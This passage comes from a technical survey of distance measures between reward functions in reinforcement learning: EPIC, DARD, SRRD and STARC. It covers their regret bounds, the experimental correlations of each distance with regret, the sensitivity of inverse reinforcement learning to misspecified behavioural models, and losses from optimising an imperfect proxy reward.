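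They then trained agents on each reward function and measured their returns under the true reward, in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better. The two EPIC columns use transitions from a random policy and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, respectively.

| Reward used in training | EPIC, random | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
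|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. The evidence for finer distinctions is weak. In the second maze, the preference model led to better returns than regression or even the true reward, although its distance was greater. Four learned rewards in two clusters also provide little data for estimating how distance relates to return.

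The AIRL results illustrate why someone might want a reward distance. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained on the finished rewards did badly, consistent with the large EPIC distances.

EPIC distances can depend heavily on which states the behaviour covers, as Mirage shows. Under random behaviour, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned model, and under expert behaviour its distance was only 0.00005, because the agent almost never visited the false goal. Its distance revealed the flaw only under the mixture of the two. For the learned rewards, the distances changed by less than a factor of two across the three kinds of behaviour. But when the researchers confined a random agent to a tiny area away from the goal, the regression model's distance was 0.71, larger than the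 worse AIRL model's 0.56.

These experiments took the coverage distribution from recorded behaviour, in which the next state depends on the state and action. The proof of the regret bound relies on the identity between correlation and L2 distance, which does not generally hold for such a distribution. The results are therefore evidence that EPIC is useful in practice, but they do not test the bound.

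EPIC's speed is less open to dispute. In a simpler task with an agent moving along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies for the same reward functions would have taken more than four hours.

### DARD: comparing rewards on possible transitions

Hand-written reward functions usually give sensible values for impossible transitions, but learned ones may not, because their training data contain no such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that step is likely to be arbitrary, but EPIC includes such steps in its averages.

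Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the random next states with ones from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still include impossible steps, since S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but these steps tend to be much closer to real ones. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does, so its unit is still the spread of the rewards.

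Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They built a reward function that matched the true reward on possible transitions and was random noise on all others. Its DARD distance from the true reward was 0 in both environments. Its EPIC distance, computed with transitions from a random policy, was 0.64 in Bouncing Balls and 0.53 in Reacher, although agents trained on it did well. The next table shows the results for learned rewards, also with transitions from a random policy. Higher returns are better.

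| Environment and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but by a small margin given the difference of about 50 in return. When the researchers also trained the regression model on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls dropped from 0.690 to 0.014, which supports their explanation of EPIC's errors.

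DARD needs a good model of the dynamics and assumes they will not change much. It also works poorly where all the transitions from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, the task where EPIC had done well.

They give no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether one exists. A small example rules one out for normalised regret. In the two-room environment, suppose each action leads to either room with equal probability. Two reward functions both give 1 for staying and −1 for moving when the action is a, and the reverse when it is b. These rewards average zero for each action, so they affect no policy's value. The first function also adds 0.01 for a and subtracts 0.01 for b, and the second does the opposite. DARD's canonicalisation leaves both functions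 unchanged, and the distance between them is about 0.01, but the normalised regret from optimising the wrong one is 1. DARD avoids the rewards on impossible transitions that distorted EPIC's distances, but next-state redistribution can still inflate the divisor when every transition is possible, as it is here.

### SRRD: comparing rewards from few samples

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that both distances also need plenty of data. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 states, so if some action could link every pair of states, there would be at least 10,000 possible transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, and a short recording contains even fewer.

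To cancel shaping, EPIC must average over the same next states everywhere. With sparse data, the average for each state covers only the next states that follow it in the sample. These differ from state to state, so some shaping remains, and the amount varies between transitions. The Pearson step removes only a constant shared by all transitions, so it cannot remove the remaining shaping.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further average-reward terms to the canonicalisation, so that shaping cancels more completely when the samples are uneven. Like EPIC, it then uses the Pearson distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues avoid methods that estimate policy values, because this can take about as much computation as training a policy. Dividing by the value range would require the values of both the best and the worst policy.

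They tested SRRD in seven domains, including gridworlds, Bouncing Balls, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records, and found it more robust than EPIC and DARD when samples were sparse. In one test, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from. SRRD put rewards from the same agent closer together and those from different agents further apart. These results are good evidence that SRRD copes with missing data but weaker evidence about regret, since two agents can be easy to tell apart even when following one agent's reward instead of the other's would cause very little regret.

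## STARC: distances tied to the value range

EPIC does not bound normalised regret, because next-state redistribution can inflate its divisor without changing any policy's value. Skalse and colleagues therefore remove redistribution as well as shaping before dividing. They call the resulting distances STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics and prove that they all bound normalised regret from above and below, up to constant factors. Redistribution depends on the transition dynamics, so each STARC distance applies to only one environment.

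### A family of distances in three steps

A STARC metric compares R1 and R2 as follows.

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward function R by its representative c(R), so that shaping and redistribution no longer make a difference. As before, c must be linear.
2. **Divide by a norm.** Let s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), where n is any norm on the canonicalised rewards. If c(R) is zero, it stays zero.
3. **Measure the distance.** Let d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)), where m is the norm of the difference or any other metric that agrees with a norm up to constant factors. The angle between the two functions also qualifies.

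The value range can serve as n because it is a norm on canonicalised rewards, but the L2 norm, the sum of the absolute rewards and the largest absolute reward are also allowed. Whichever norm a STARC metric divides by, its guarantees are about regret as a share of the value range.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues propose a formula that they call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

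Here S′ is the random next state after action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected discounted reward under R from starting in s and following a fixed policy. This can be any policy, but it must be the same for every reward function.

Averaging over S′ removes redistribution because it leaves only the expected reward of each state and action. V acts as a potential and removes shaping. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward but lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state s, so the two changes cancel.

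In the three-action example, if the fixed policy picks actions at random, V = 6. The formula then subtracts 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6 from each reward, which turns R1 into (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). If the fixed policy is "always a", V = 10 and R1 becomes (0, −0.2, −1). In both cases the fixed policy has a value of zero after the subtraction, so VAL in effect measures every other policy against it.

VAL also fixes the problem in the two-room example from the last section, where EPIC put two reward functions with opposite rankings only 0.01 apart. Under the random policy, V is 0 in both rooms. VAL therefore assigns 0.01 to a and −0.01 to b under R3, whatever the next state, and the reverse under R4. This removes the large rewards on impossible transitions and makes the canonicalised functions exact opposites.

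VAL can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities. It requires only sampled transitions and an estimate of V, both of which ordinary reinforcement learning methods can supply. Skalse and colleagues add that V could come from a different, more convenient environment. This works for shaping but not, in general, for redistribution, because if the other environment allows transitions that are impossible in the original one, the arbitrary rewards on those transitions affect V and therefore the canonicalised reward.

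Skalse and Abate's standard version canonicalises each reward function R by projecting it onto the directions parallel to the polytope. The projection has the smallest L2 norm of all the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. The version then divides each projection by its L2 norm and takes half the L2 distance between the results, as in EPIC but with an unweighted norm.

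This minimal L2 version is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the projection takes too much computation.

### What soundness and completeness promise

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions R1 and R2 and all policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

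J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

The condition is that switching from π1 to π2 does not lower value under R2. The left-hand side is how much the switch lowers value under R1. Dividing it by the value range gives normalised regret.

Completeness is the reverse requirement. There must be a positive constant L such that, for all R1 and R2, at least one pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) satisfies

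J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

Any two trivial rewards must also be at distance zero.

Let W be the largest normalised regret over all pairs of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). If R1 is not trivial, the two properties together amount to

L · d(R1, R2) ≤ W ≤ U · d(R1, R2)

Soundness prevents two reward functions from being close together when optimising one is disastrous under the other, and completeness prevents them from being far apart when mistaking one for the other would lose almost no value.

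### Why every STARC metric is sound

The proof begins with the fact that if two reward functions differ by at most δ on every transition, any policy's values under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). This holds because the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ).

If no policy's value differs by more than B between two reward functions, an agent that switches to a policy at least as good under the first can lose at most 2B under the second. In the worst case, the old policy is worth B more under the second function than under the first, and the new policy is worth B less.

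Skalse and colleagues apply both facts to the standardised rewards s(R1) and s(R2). With finitely many states and actions, all norms agree up to constant factors, so a small STARC distance also means the standardised rewards differ little on every transition. The regret under s(R1) is therefore at most 2K · d(R1, R2) for some constant K.

This regret is still in the units of s(R1). Step two of the definition divided every difference in value by n(c(R1)), so multiplying by it restores the original units:

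J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ n(c(R1)) · 2K · d(R1, R2)

So far the bound resembles the one for EPIC, with the size of the reward as a factor. The last step replaces that size with the value range. Since n and the value range are both norms on the canonicalised rewards, there is a constant Kₛ such that

n(c(R1)) ≤ Kₛ · (max J1 − min J1)

for every R1. Setting U = 2K · Kₛ completes the proof. The last step would fail for EPIC, whose canonicalised rewards can be nonzero and still have a value range of zero.

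In the three-action example, the minimal L2 version has a K of 20, a factor of 10 from the discounting times a factor of 2 from the ½ in the distance. Kₛ is about 0.082, the largest ratio of L2 norm to value range among rewards that average zero. So U is about 3.3. The reward function (0.9, 1, 0) is at a distance of 0.14 from R1, so the normalised regret is at most 0.46.

### Why every STARC metric is complete

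This proof uses the polytope of occupancy measures. Each non-trivial reward function gives a direction within the polytope along which J rises fastest, and policies of equal value lie on planes perpendicular to that direction. If the directions for R1 and R2 differ, some policies with equal value under R2 have different values under R1.

Skalse and colleagues first show that the angle θ between the two directions is at least a constant times the STARC distance. Since the polytope is not flat within its own space, it contains a ball of some diameter w. Consider the diameter of this ball that is perpendicular to R2's direction and lies in the same plane as both directions. The policies at its two ends tie under R2, but under R1 their values differ by

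ℓ · w · sin θ

where ℓ is the length of the part of R1 that is parallel to the polytope. For angles up to 90°, sin θ is at least 2θ/π, so the difference is at least a constant times ℓ · d(R1, R2). One more constant converts ℓ into the value range.

The published proof also uses a tied pair for larger angles, where the argument fails. At 180°, any two policies that tie under R2 also tie under R1, so the pair gives no regret. An easy repair for θ above 90° is to use the diameter along R1's direction instead. Moving from its upper end to its lower end lowers the value under R1 by ℓ · w and raises the value under R2.

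### Agreement up to constant factors

Suppose two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. Then W is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂, so

d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂

Swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. All STARC metrics, and any other distances with both properties, therefore agree with one another up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics significantly.

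​That conclusion sets constant factors aside, and in practice they often matter.

Two STARC metrics can disagree about which reward function is closer to R1. In the minimal L2 version, (0.9, 1, 0) is at a distance of 0.14 from R1 and (1, 0.51, 0) is at 0.16. A version that uses the value range in both of the last two steps reverses the order, with distances of 0.30 and 0.29 respectively.

### Using the value range as both norm and distance

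In that version, the constants become simple. For non-trivial rewards, write j1 for J1 divided by the value range of R1, and j2 for J2 divided by the value range of R2. Let D = j1 − j2. The distance is the value range of the difference between the two rescaled rewards:

d(R1, R2) = max D − min D

Canonicalisation makes no difference to this number, because shaping and redistribution don't affect the value range.

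Take any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). Then j2(π2) − j2(π1) is not negative, so adding it to the normalised regret cannot make the total smaller:

j1(π1) − j1(π2)
≤ j1(π1) − j1(π2) + j2(π2) − j2(π1)
= D(π1) − D(π2)
≤ max D − min D

The first line is the normalised regret and the last is the distance, so normalised regret is at most the distance, with a constant of 1 in every environment. This follows from the definitions alone and needs no conversion between norms.

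To derive a lower limit, we can shift the rescaled values so that the worst policy is worth 0 and the best is worth 1 under each reward function. Suppose some policy is worth p under R2 and p + g under R1, with g positive. A mixture that follows the best policy for R2 with probability p and the worst policy for R1 otherwise is worth at least p under R2 and at most p under R1. Switching from the policy to this mixture therefore lowers the value under R1 by at least g without lowering it under R2. If the policy is instead worth p − g under R1, the same holds for switching to the policy from a mixture that follows the best policy for R1 with probability p and the worst policy for R2 otherwise.

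W is therefore at least as large as the biggest gap between any policy's two rescaled values. The distance is at most twice that gap, so

½ · d(R1, R2) ≤ W ≤ d(R1, R2)

As a check, take R1 = (1, 0.8, 0) and R2 = (0.9, 1, 0). Both have a value range of 10. D is 0.1 for "always a", −0.2 for "always b" and 0 for "always c", so the distance is 0.3. The worst case is a switch from "always a" to a mixture that takes b 90% of the time and c 10%. Both policies have value 9 under R2, but their values under R1 are 10 and 7.2, so the normalised regret is 0.28. An agent that fully optimises R2 always takes b and has a normalised regret of 0.2.

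The next table gives the same quantities for other reward functions. In this one-state environment, the minimal L2 distances equal the EPIC distances from the last section.

| Compared with R1 | Minimal L2 distance | Value-range distance | W | Normalised regret from full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.79, 0) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
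| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0.8) | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0 |
| −R1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither limit can be tightened in general, because (1, 0.5, 0) reaches the upper limit and −R1 reaches the lower one. A distance above 1 gives little information about the exact loss, since normalised regret cannot exceed 1. The minimal L2 distance is not itself a limit on regret, as it is only half of W for (0.9, 1, 0).

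The value-range distance has simple constants, but computing it requires solving six optimisation problems to find the best and worst policies for R1, for R2 and for the difference between the rescaled rewards. In a small environment these are linear programmes, but in a large one they require training six policies, which is the kind of work that EPIC was meant to avoid.

### What the guarantees leave open

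For other STARC metrics, U depends on the environment and can be large. Suppose an agent chooses between actions a and b at every step. In its home state, either action has a 0.1% chance of moving it to a second state, from which it always returns home after one step. One reward function gives 1 for a and −1 for b in the second state, and 0.01 for a and −0.01 for b at home. Another is identical except that the signs at home are reversed.

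The minimal L2 distance between these two functions is about 0.01, because the rewards in the second state account for nearly all of the norm. But when γ = 0.9 and the agent starts at home, it spends only about 0.009 discounted steps out of ten in the second state, so the choice at home matters far more. Optimising the wrong function gives a normalised regret of about 0.92. U is therefore at least about 90 in this environment, and it can grow about tenfold if the second state becomes ten times rarer. The value-range distance between the two functions is 1.83.

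This is close to the failure of EPIC, except that U is finite for any given environment. Someone who is reassured by a minimal L2 distance of 0.01 makes much the same mistake in either case.

The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, because norms on infinite-dimensional spaces need not agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues estimate STARC distances in continuous environments by sampling, but the general theorems don't apply there. The two limits for the value-range distance still hold in continuous environments if the value ranges are finite and positive, with the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of the values replacing the maximum and minimum.

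W may also be stricter than some users need, since it covers every pair of policies. In the table, (1, 0.5, 0) has a W of 0.30, yet an agent that fully optimises it loses nothing under R1. The strict test makes sense if the agent may stop training early or lose access to the action it ranks highest. A weaker test would be enough if the agent will certainly reach the optimum in a fixed environment.

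Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, which brings together much of Skalse and Abate's work, suggests looking for more permissive distances that guarantee less than a bound on worst-case regret. It also lists settings that the theory does not yet cover, including multi-agent environments, partially observable environments, dynamics that depend on history, and environments in which something can predict the agent's actions.

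### How much error inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so it has to assume something about how behaviour follows from reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one, measuring the distance with the minimal L2 version of STARC.

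Skalse and Abate consider three common assumptions, or behavioural models, about how the observed agent acts. The optimality model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by α. All three models use exponential discounting, although they point out that a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

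Setting aside some technical conditions, a model tolerates an error in its assumptions up to a level ε if every reward function that explains the observed behaviour under the model lies within ε of the true one. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, Skalse and Abate show that the tolerated errors are exactly those where the agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of its true one.

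A wrong value of β or α does no harm under STARC, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which STARC ignores. For example, doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the reward.

Even when the optimality model is correct, the observed behaviour may not determine the reward closely. In the three-action example, R1 and (1, 0, 0.8) both lead to "always a", so an observer can't distinguish them, although the distance between them is 0.76. For small enough ε, the optimality model tolerates no errors, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

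More surprisingly, if the discount is wrong by any amount, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. This is because shaping cancels only at the discount used to construct it. Suppose a reward is shaped with γ = 0.9 and one state has a potential of 1,000. An agent with that discount behaves as before. With γ = 0.91, however, the shaped reward contains a leftover penalty of (0.91 − 0.90) × 1,000 = 10 every time the agent enters that state.

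Two reward functions with large enough potentials of opposite signs can produce identical behaviour at one discount and almost opposite rankings at another, where the distance between them is close to 1. By the triangle inequality, any single inferred reward must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, which is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but it corresponds to an angle of 60°, and orthogonal functions are about 0.71 apart.

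The same limit of 0.5 applies to errors in the transition dynamics, because the changes that redistribution makes to the reward average to zero only under the transition probabilities used to construct them. For example, if two equally likely outcomes have rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, the average is zero, but raising the probability of the first from 50% to 51% raises the average to 20.

A single pair of reward functions is enough to establish these worst-case results, so they rule out a general guarantee without showing that the typical error is large. The pairs in these examples involve very large rewards that cancel almost exactly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such pairs in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true reward remains among the candidates. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that wrong behavioural models can cause large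 errors in the inferred reward, but that making the models more accurate reduces those errors.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed policy can contain even small errors, no limit below the maximum distance of 1 is possible for any behavioural model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. Their proof uses almost trivial rewards, which can give policies opposite rankings but lead to nearly the same behaviour. Restricting reward functions to a fixed L2 norm does not help, because shaping and redistribution can give an almost trivial reward any norm above a small minimum.

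Fixing the value range would help, at least for the Boltzmann-rational model. Canonicalised rewards with a value range of 1 form a closed and bounded set, and within that set different rewards always lead to different policies. Policies that are close enough must therefore come from rewards that are close, although how close the policies must be still depends on the environment.

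## What experiments show about normalisation

All STARC distances agree with one another up to constant factors, but the theory doesn't say how large those factors typically are. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well each distance predicts the loss from training an agent on the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues computed 222 distances for 49,152 pairs of reward functions and measured how well each distance correlated with normalised regret. Dividing by a norm was essential for a high correlation. Without this step, no distance had a correlation above 0.34, while the best distance overall reached 0.88.

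### The random environments

Each environment had 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, and the agent was equally likely to start in any state. On average, an action could lead to about five states, and the other transitions were practically impossible. Skalse and colleagues filled each reward function with random numbers and then altered many of the functions at random. They multiplied about 70% of them by a number between 0 and 10, added a constant to 30%, applied potential shaping to half, and set nearly all the rewards to zero in 20%.

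Two random reward functions with thousands of entries are almost always close to orthogonal, so comparing only such pairs would have given nearly the same distance every time. To get a wider spread of distances, Skalse and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced steps along the straight line from one function to the other and compared the first function with the one at each step. They did this for 16 lines in each of 192 environments, for a total of 49,152 comparisons. Comparisons along the same line are closely related, so the number of independent observations is much smaller.

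The measure of regret uses the value range as its unit. If π1 is optimal for R1 and π2 is optimal for R2, it is the average of the normalised regrets in the two directions:

½ × ( [J1(π1) − J1(π2)] / [max J1 − min J1] + [J2(π2) − J2(π1)] / [max J2 − min J2] )

Averaging the losses in both directions makes the measure symmetric, like the distances. In the three-action example, with R1 = (1, 0.8, 0) and R2 = (0.9, 1, 0), optimising R2 loses 0.2 of the range under R1 and optimising R1 loses 0.1 of the range under R2, so the average is 0.15.

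The published formula differs from this one in its second denominator, which uses the worst policy for the reward function at the far end of the line when it should use the worst policy for R2. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, some denominators are too small and the study overstates some regrets.

### Correlations with regret

Each distance combines a canonicalisation, a norm to divide by and a norm for measuring the final distance. The table gives the main results. The first column of figures is for distances calculated without the division and measured with the L2 norm. The next two are for distances that use the same norm for dividing and measuring, and the last gives the lowest and highest correlations among all the versions that include the division.

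| Canonicalisation | No division | L2 norms | L1 norms | All versions with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.048 to 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.052 to 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.095 to 0.861 |
| VAL without next-state averaging | 0.123 | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.044 to 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 to 0.873 |

A sixth canonicalisation removes shaping by finding the smallest equivalent reward function. It had the same correlation as EPIC with L2 norms. The published total of 223 measures includes regret itself.

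The original EPIC and DARD use L2 norms, and their correlations with regret are 0.778 and 0.782. VAL, the only one of these canonicalisations that removes next-state redistribution, reaches 0.856 with L2 norms and 0.873 with L1 norms. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in regret that a linear fit explains, which with L2 norms is 61% for EPIC and 73% for VAL. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the canonicalisation averages over next states, so under L2 norms that step alone raises the correlation from 0.782 to 0.856.

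VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. This is stronger evidence for VAL than the fact, which Skalse and colleagues point out, that eight of the ten best distances use it, because those eight are two distances counted four times each. The study included weighted norms, which count each transition in proportion to its probability. VAL gives all the next states of an action the same reward, so for L1 and L2 norms the weighting only multiplies the result by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation.

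The choice of norm can matter as much as the choice of canonicalisation. DARD with its best pair of norms (0.861) beats VAL with L2 norms. The best distance (0.876) uses VAL without next-state averaging and measures the final distance with a weighted L1 norm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that ignoring impossible transitions may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

### What the division contributes

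With VAL, skipping the division lowers the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.17, depending on the norm used for the final distance. The three-action example shows why. After canonicalisation, the L2 distance between R1 and (0.9, 1, 0) is about 0.22. If we multiply both functions by 10, the distance becomes 2.2, but the normalised regret is still 0.15. Most reward functions in the study had a random multiplier, so the undivided distances largely measured those multipliers.

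Canonicalisation doesn't help unless division follows it. With L2 distances, raw rewards have a correlation of 0.304 without division and 0.618 with it. Canonicalising with VAL gives 0.146 without division and 0.856 with it. Skalse and colleagues do not explain why canonicalising without dividing does worse than doing neither, but both correlations (0.146 and 0.304) are too low to be very useful.

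The size of this effect depends on the design of the experiment. The regret measure ignores scale and the rewards had random scales, so a distance that keeps the scale was bound to do badly. That distance would have done better if all the rewards had been in a common unit, such as pounds. The design is realistic for learned rewards whose scale is arbitrary, but the fall from 0.856 to 0.146 isn't a general estimate of how much normalisation helps.

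### Norms that don't match

Dividing by the wrong norm can be as bad as not dividing. The EPIC canonicalisation has a correlation of 0.052 when the divisor is the weighted maximum norm and the final distance is the ordinary maximum norm, which is the largest difference on any transition. Swapping the norms used for the divisor and the distance can also change the correlation substantially. VAL without next-state averaging has a correlation of 0.876 with an ordinary L1 divisor and a weighted L1 distance, but −0.035 with the two norms swapped.

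In both failures, impossible transitions barely affect the divisor but have their full effect on the distance. Suppose a reward function has rewards of about 0.01 on possible transitions and 1 on impossible ones. A weighted divisor is then close to 0.01, so dividing by it raises the rewards on impossible transitions to about 100, and they dominate the distance.

The sparse rewards in the study probably made this much worse. Setting every random number below 3 to zero leaves only five or six nonzero rewards among 4,096 transitions, and only about one transition in six is possible. So in roughly 40% of the sparse functions, no possible transition has a nonzero reward. The weighted norm of such a function can be almost zero. Dividing by it then produces enormous numbers, and a few such outliers are enough to destroy a correlation.

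VAL is largely unaffected because it leaves no separate rewards on impossible transitions. Its lowest correlation across all pairs of norms is 0.707. VAL is therefore less risky than the other canonicalisations for someone who doesn't know which norm suits their environment.

### The missing test of the value range

The value range appears in this study only as the denominator of regret. Skalse and colleagues proved that it can serve as the norm inside a STARC distance, but they didn't test it in that role. Doing so would have added little work, since calculating regret already requires the best and worst policies. With VAL, the correlation ranges from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, so it is hard to predict from the existing results how well the value range would have done.

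The experiment also considers only optimal policies. In a 2025 summary of the paper, Joar Skalse described the results as showing a good correlation with worst-case regret, but the theorems use a stricter measure, defining worst-case regret over all pairs of policies. For example, R1 and (1, 0.5, 0) have a worst-case normalised regret of 0.30, but the experiment's measure would be zero. This pair would therefore lower the score of a distance that tracked worst-case regret perfectly.

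Noise also limits the correlations. Skalse and colleagues estimated policy values by simulating one run from each of the 32 starting states, and because transitions are random, a single run can be far from the average. Even an ideal distance would therefore have had a correlation below 1. They call their results indicative rather than conclusive about which STARC distance is best, which seems right because the leading versions' correlations differ by less than 0.02.

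### Estimating a distance in Reacher

These distances can be computed exactly only in small environments, so Skalse and colleagues tested estimation by sampling in Reacher, the simulated robot arm on which Wulfe and colleagues had tested DARD. Each state consists of 11 continuous numbers and each action of two. The true reward penalises large actions and the arm's distance from a target.

The tested metric canonicalises each reward function with VAL, using a neural network to estimate the values of a random policy. It then divides each canonicalised reward by its L2 norm and takes the L2 distance between the results, with both the norms and the distance estimated from random transitions. It leaves out the factor of ½, so it gives 0 for equivalent rewards, about 1.41 for orthogonal ones and 2 for opposite ones.

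| Compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second target added, with a weight of 0.2 | Small | 1.26 |
| Random linear reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negated reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. The shaped copy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, so its distance should be zero, yet the estimate is almost half the maximum. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute differences. An error in either direction makes a difference of zero look positive, so errors that would cancel in an ordinary average accumulate.

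That explains why the estimate for the shaped copy is too high, but not why the estimate for the negated reward is too low. The effect of noise on the division can explain both. If the two canonicalised rewards contain independent errors, the errors increase each reward's norm, and dividing by the larger norm shrinks the signal. Because the errors are unrelated, this pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between orthogonal rewards. By the identity from the section on EPIC, the shaped copy's estimate of 0.90 means that the average product of the two normalised rewards is about 0.60 instead of 1. For the negated reward, the average product is about −0.46 instead of −1.

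EPIC has an advantage here because it can use the same sample of states and actions for every average, which cancels shaping even if the sample is small. VAL needs a separate estimate of V for each reward function, and the errors in those estimates do not cancel. When Gleave and colleagues compared equivalent hand-written rewards in a simpler task, EPIC's estimated distances were below 0.001.

A user could measure the noise by comparing a reward function with a shaped copy of itself, as this experiment did. An estimate of 1.26 for a learned reward is hard to interpret if the copy scores 0.90, and harder still if an unrelated reward scores 1.38. The Reacher test also does not link the distances to regret, because Skalse and colleagues did not train agents on these rewards.

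### Pooling the losses from over-optimisation

Karwowski and colleagues used the value range to compare losses between environments. When an agent optimises a proxy (an imperfect substitute for the true reward), the true value can rise at first and then fall. They measured how often this happens and how far the value falls. The size of the fall is the normalised drop height introduced earlier, on a scale where the worst policy has value 0 and the best has value 1.

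The experiments included grids, cliffs, trees and random environments with up to 512 states, with discounts from 0.5 to 0.99. Each proxy lay on the line between the true reward and another random reward, much as in the STARC study. Policies were then trained with increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal under the proxy. The true value rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

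Their explanation uses the polytope of occupancy measures. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction at first also raises the true value. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true value.

Comparing or averaging the sizes of the falls requires rescaling, but counting them doesn't, because changing the units of the reward doesn't change how many there are. A fall of 3 could be most of the range between the best and worst policy values in one environment and a negligible fraction of it in another, and changing the units of the reward would change the average.

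Normalisation put the falls on one scale, so Karwowski and colleagues could test what makes them larger. In further tests on random environments, the size of the fall had a correlation of 0.29 with the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but only 0.07 with the discount. The number of states had no detectable effect, and the average fall in the tests that varied it was between 2% and 3% of the value range. The angle, measured after projection onto the polytope's directions, is a STARC distance. Its correlation with the fall is much weaker than the correlations with regret in the STARC study, but the fall and regret are different quantities. A bad proxy can produce a large regret without any fall if the true value stops rising early or never rises.

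The common scale also helps in judging a remedy. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping the optimisation early, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the rule compares the gain in proxy value with the distance that the occupancy measure moves. Training stops when

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy)

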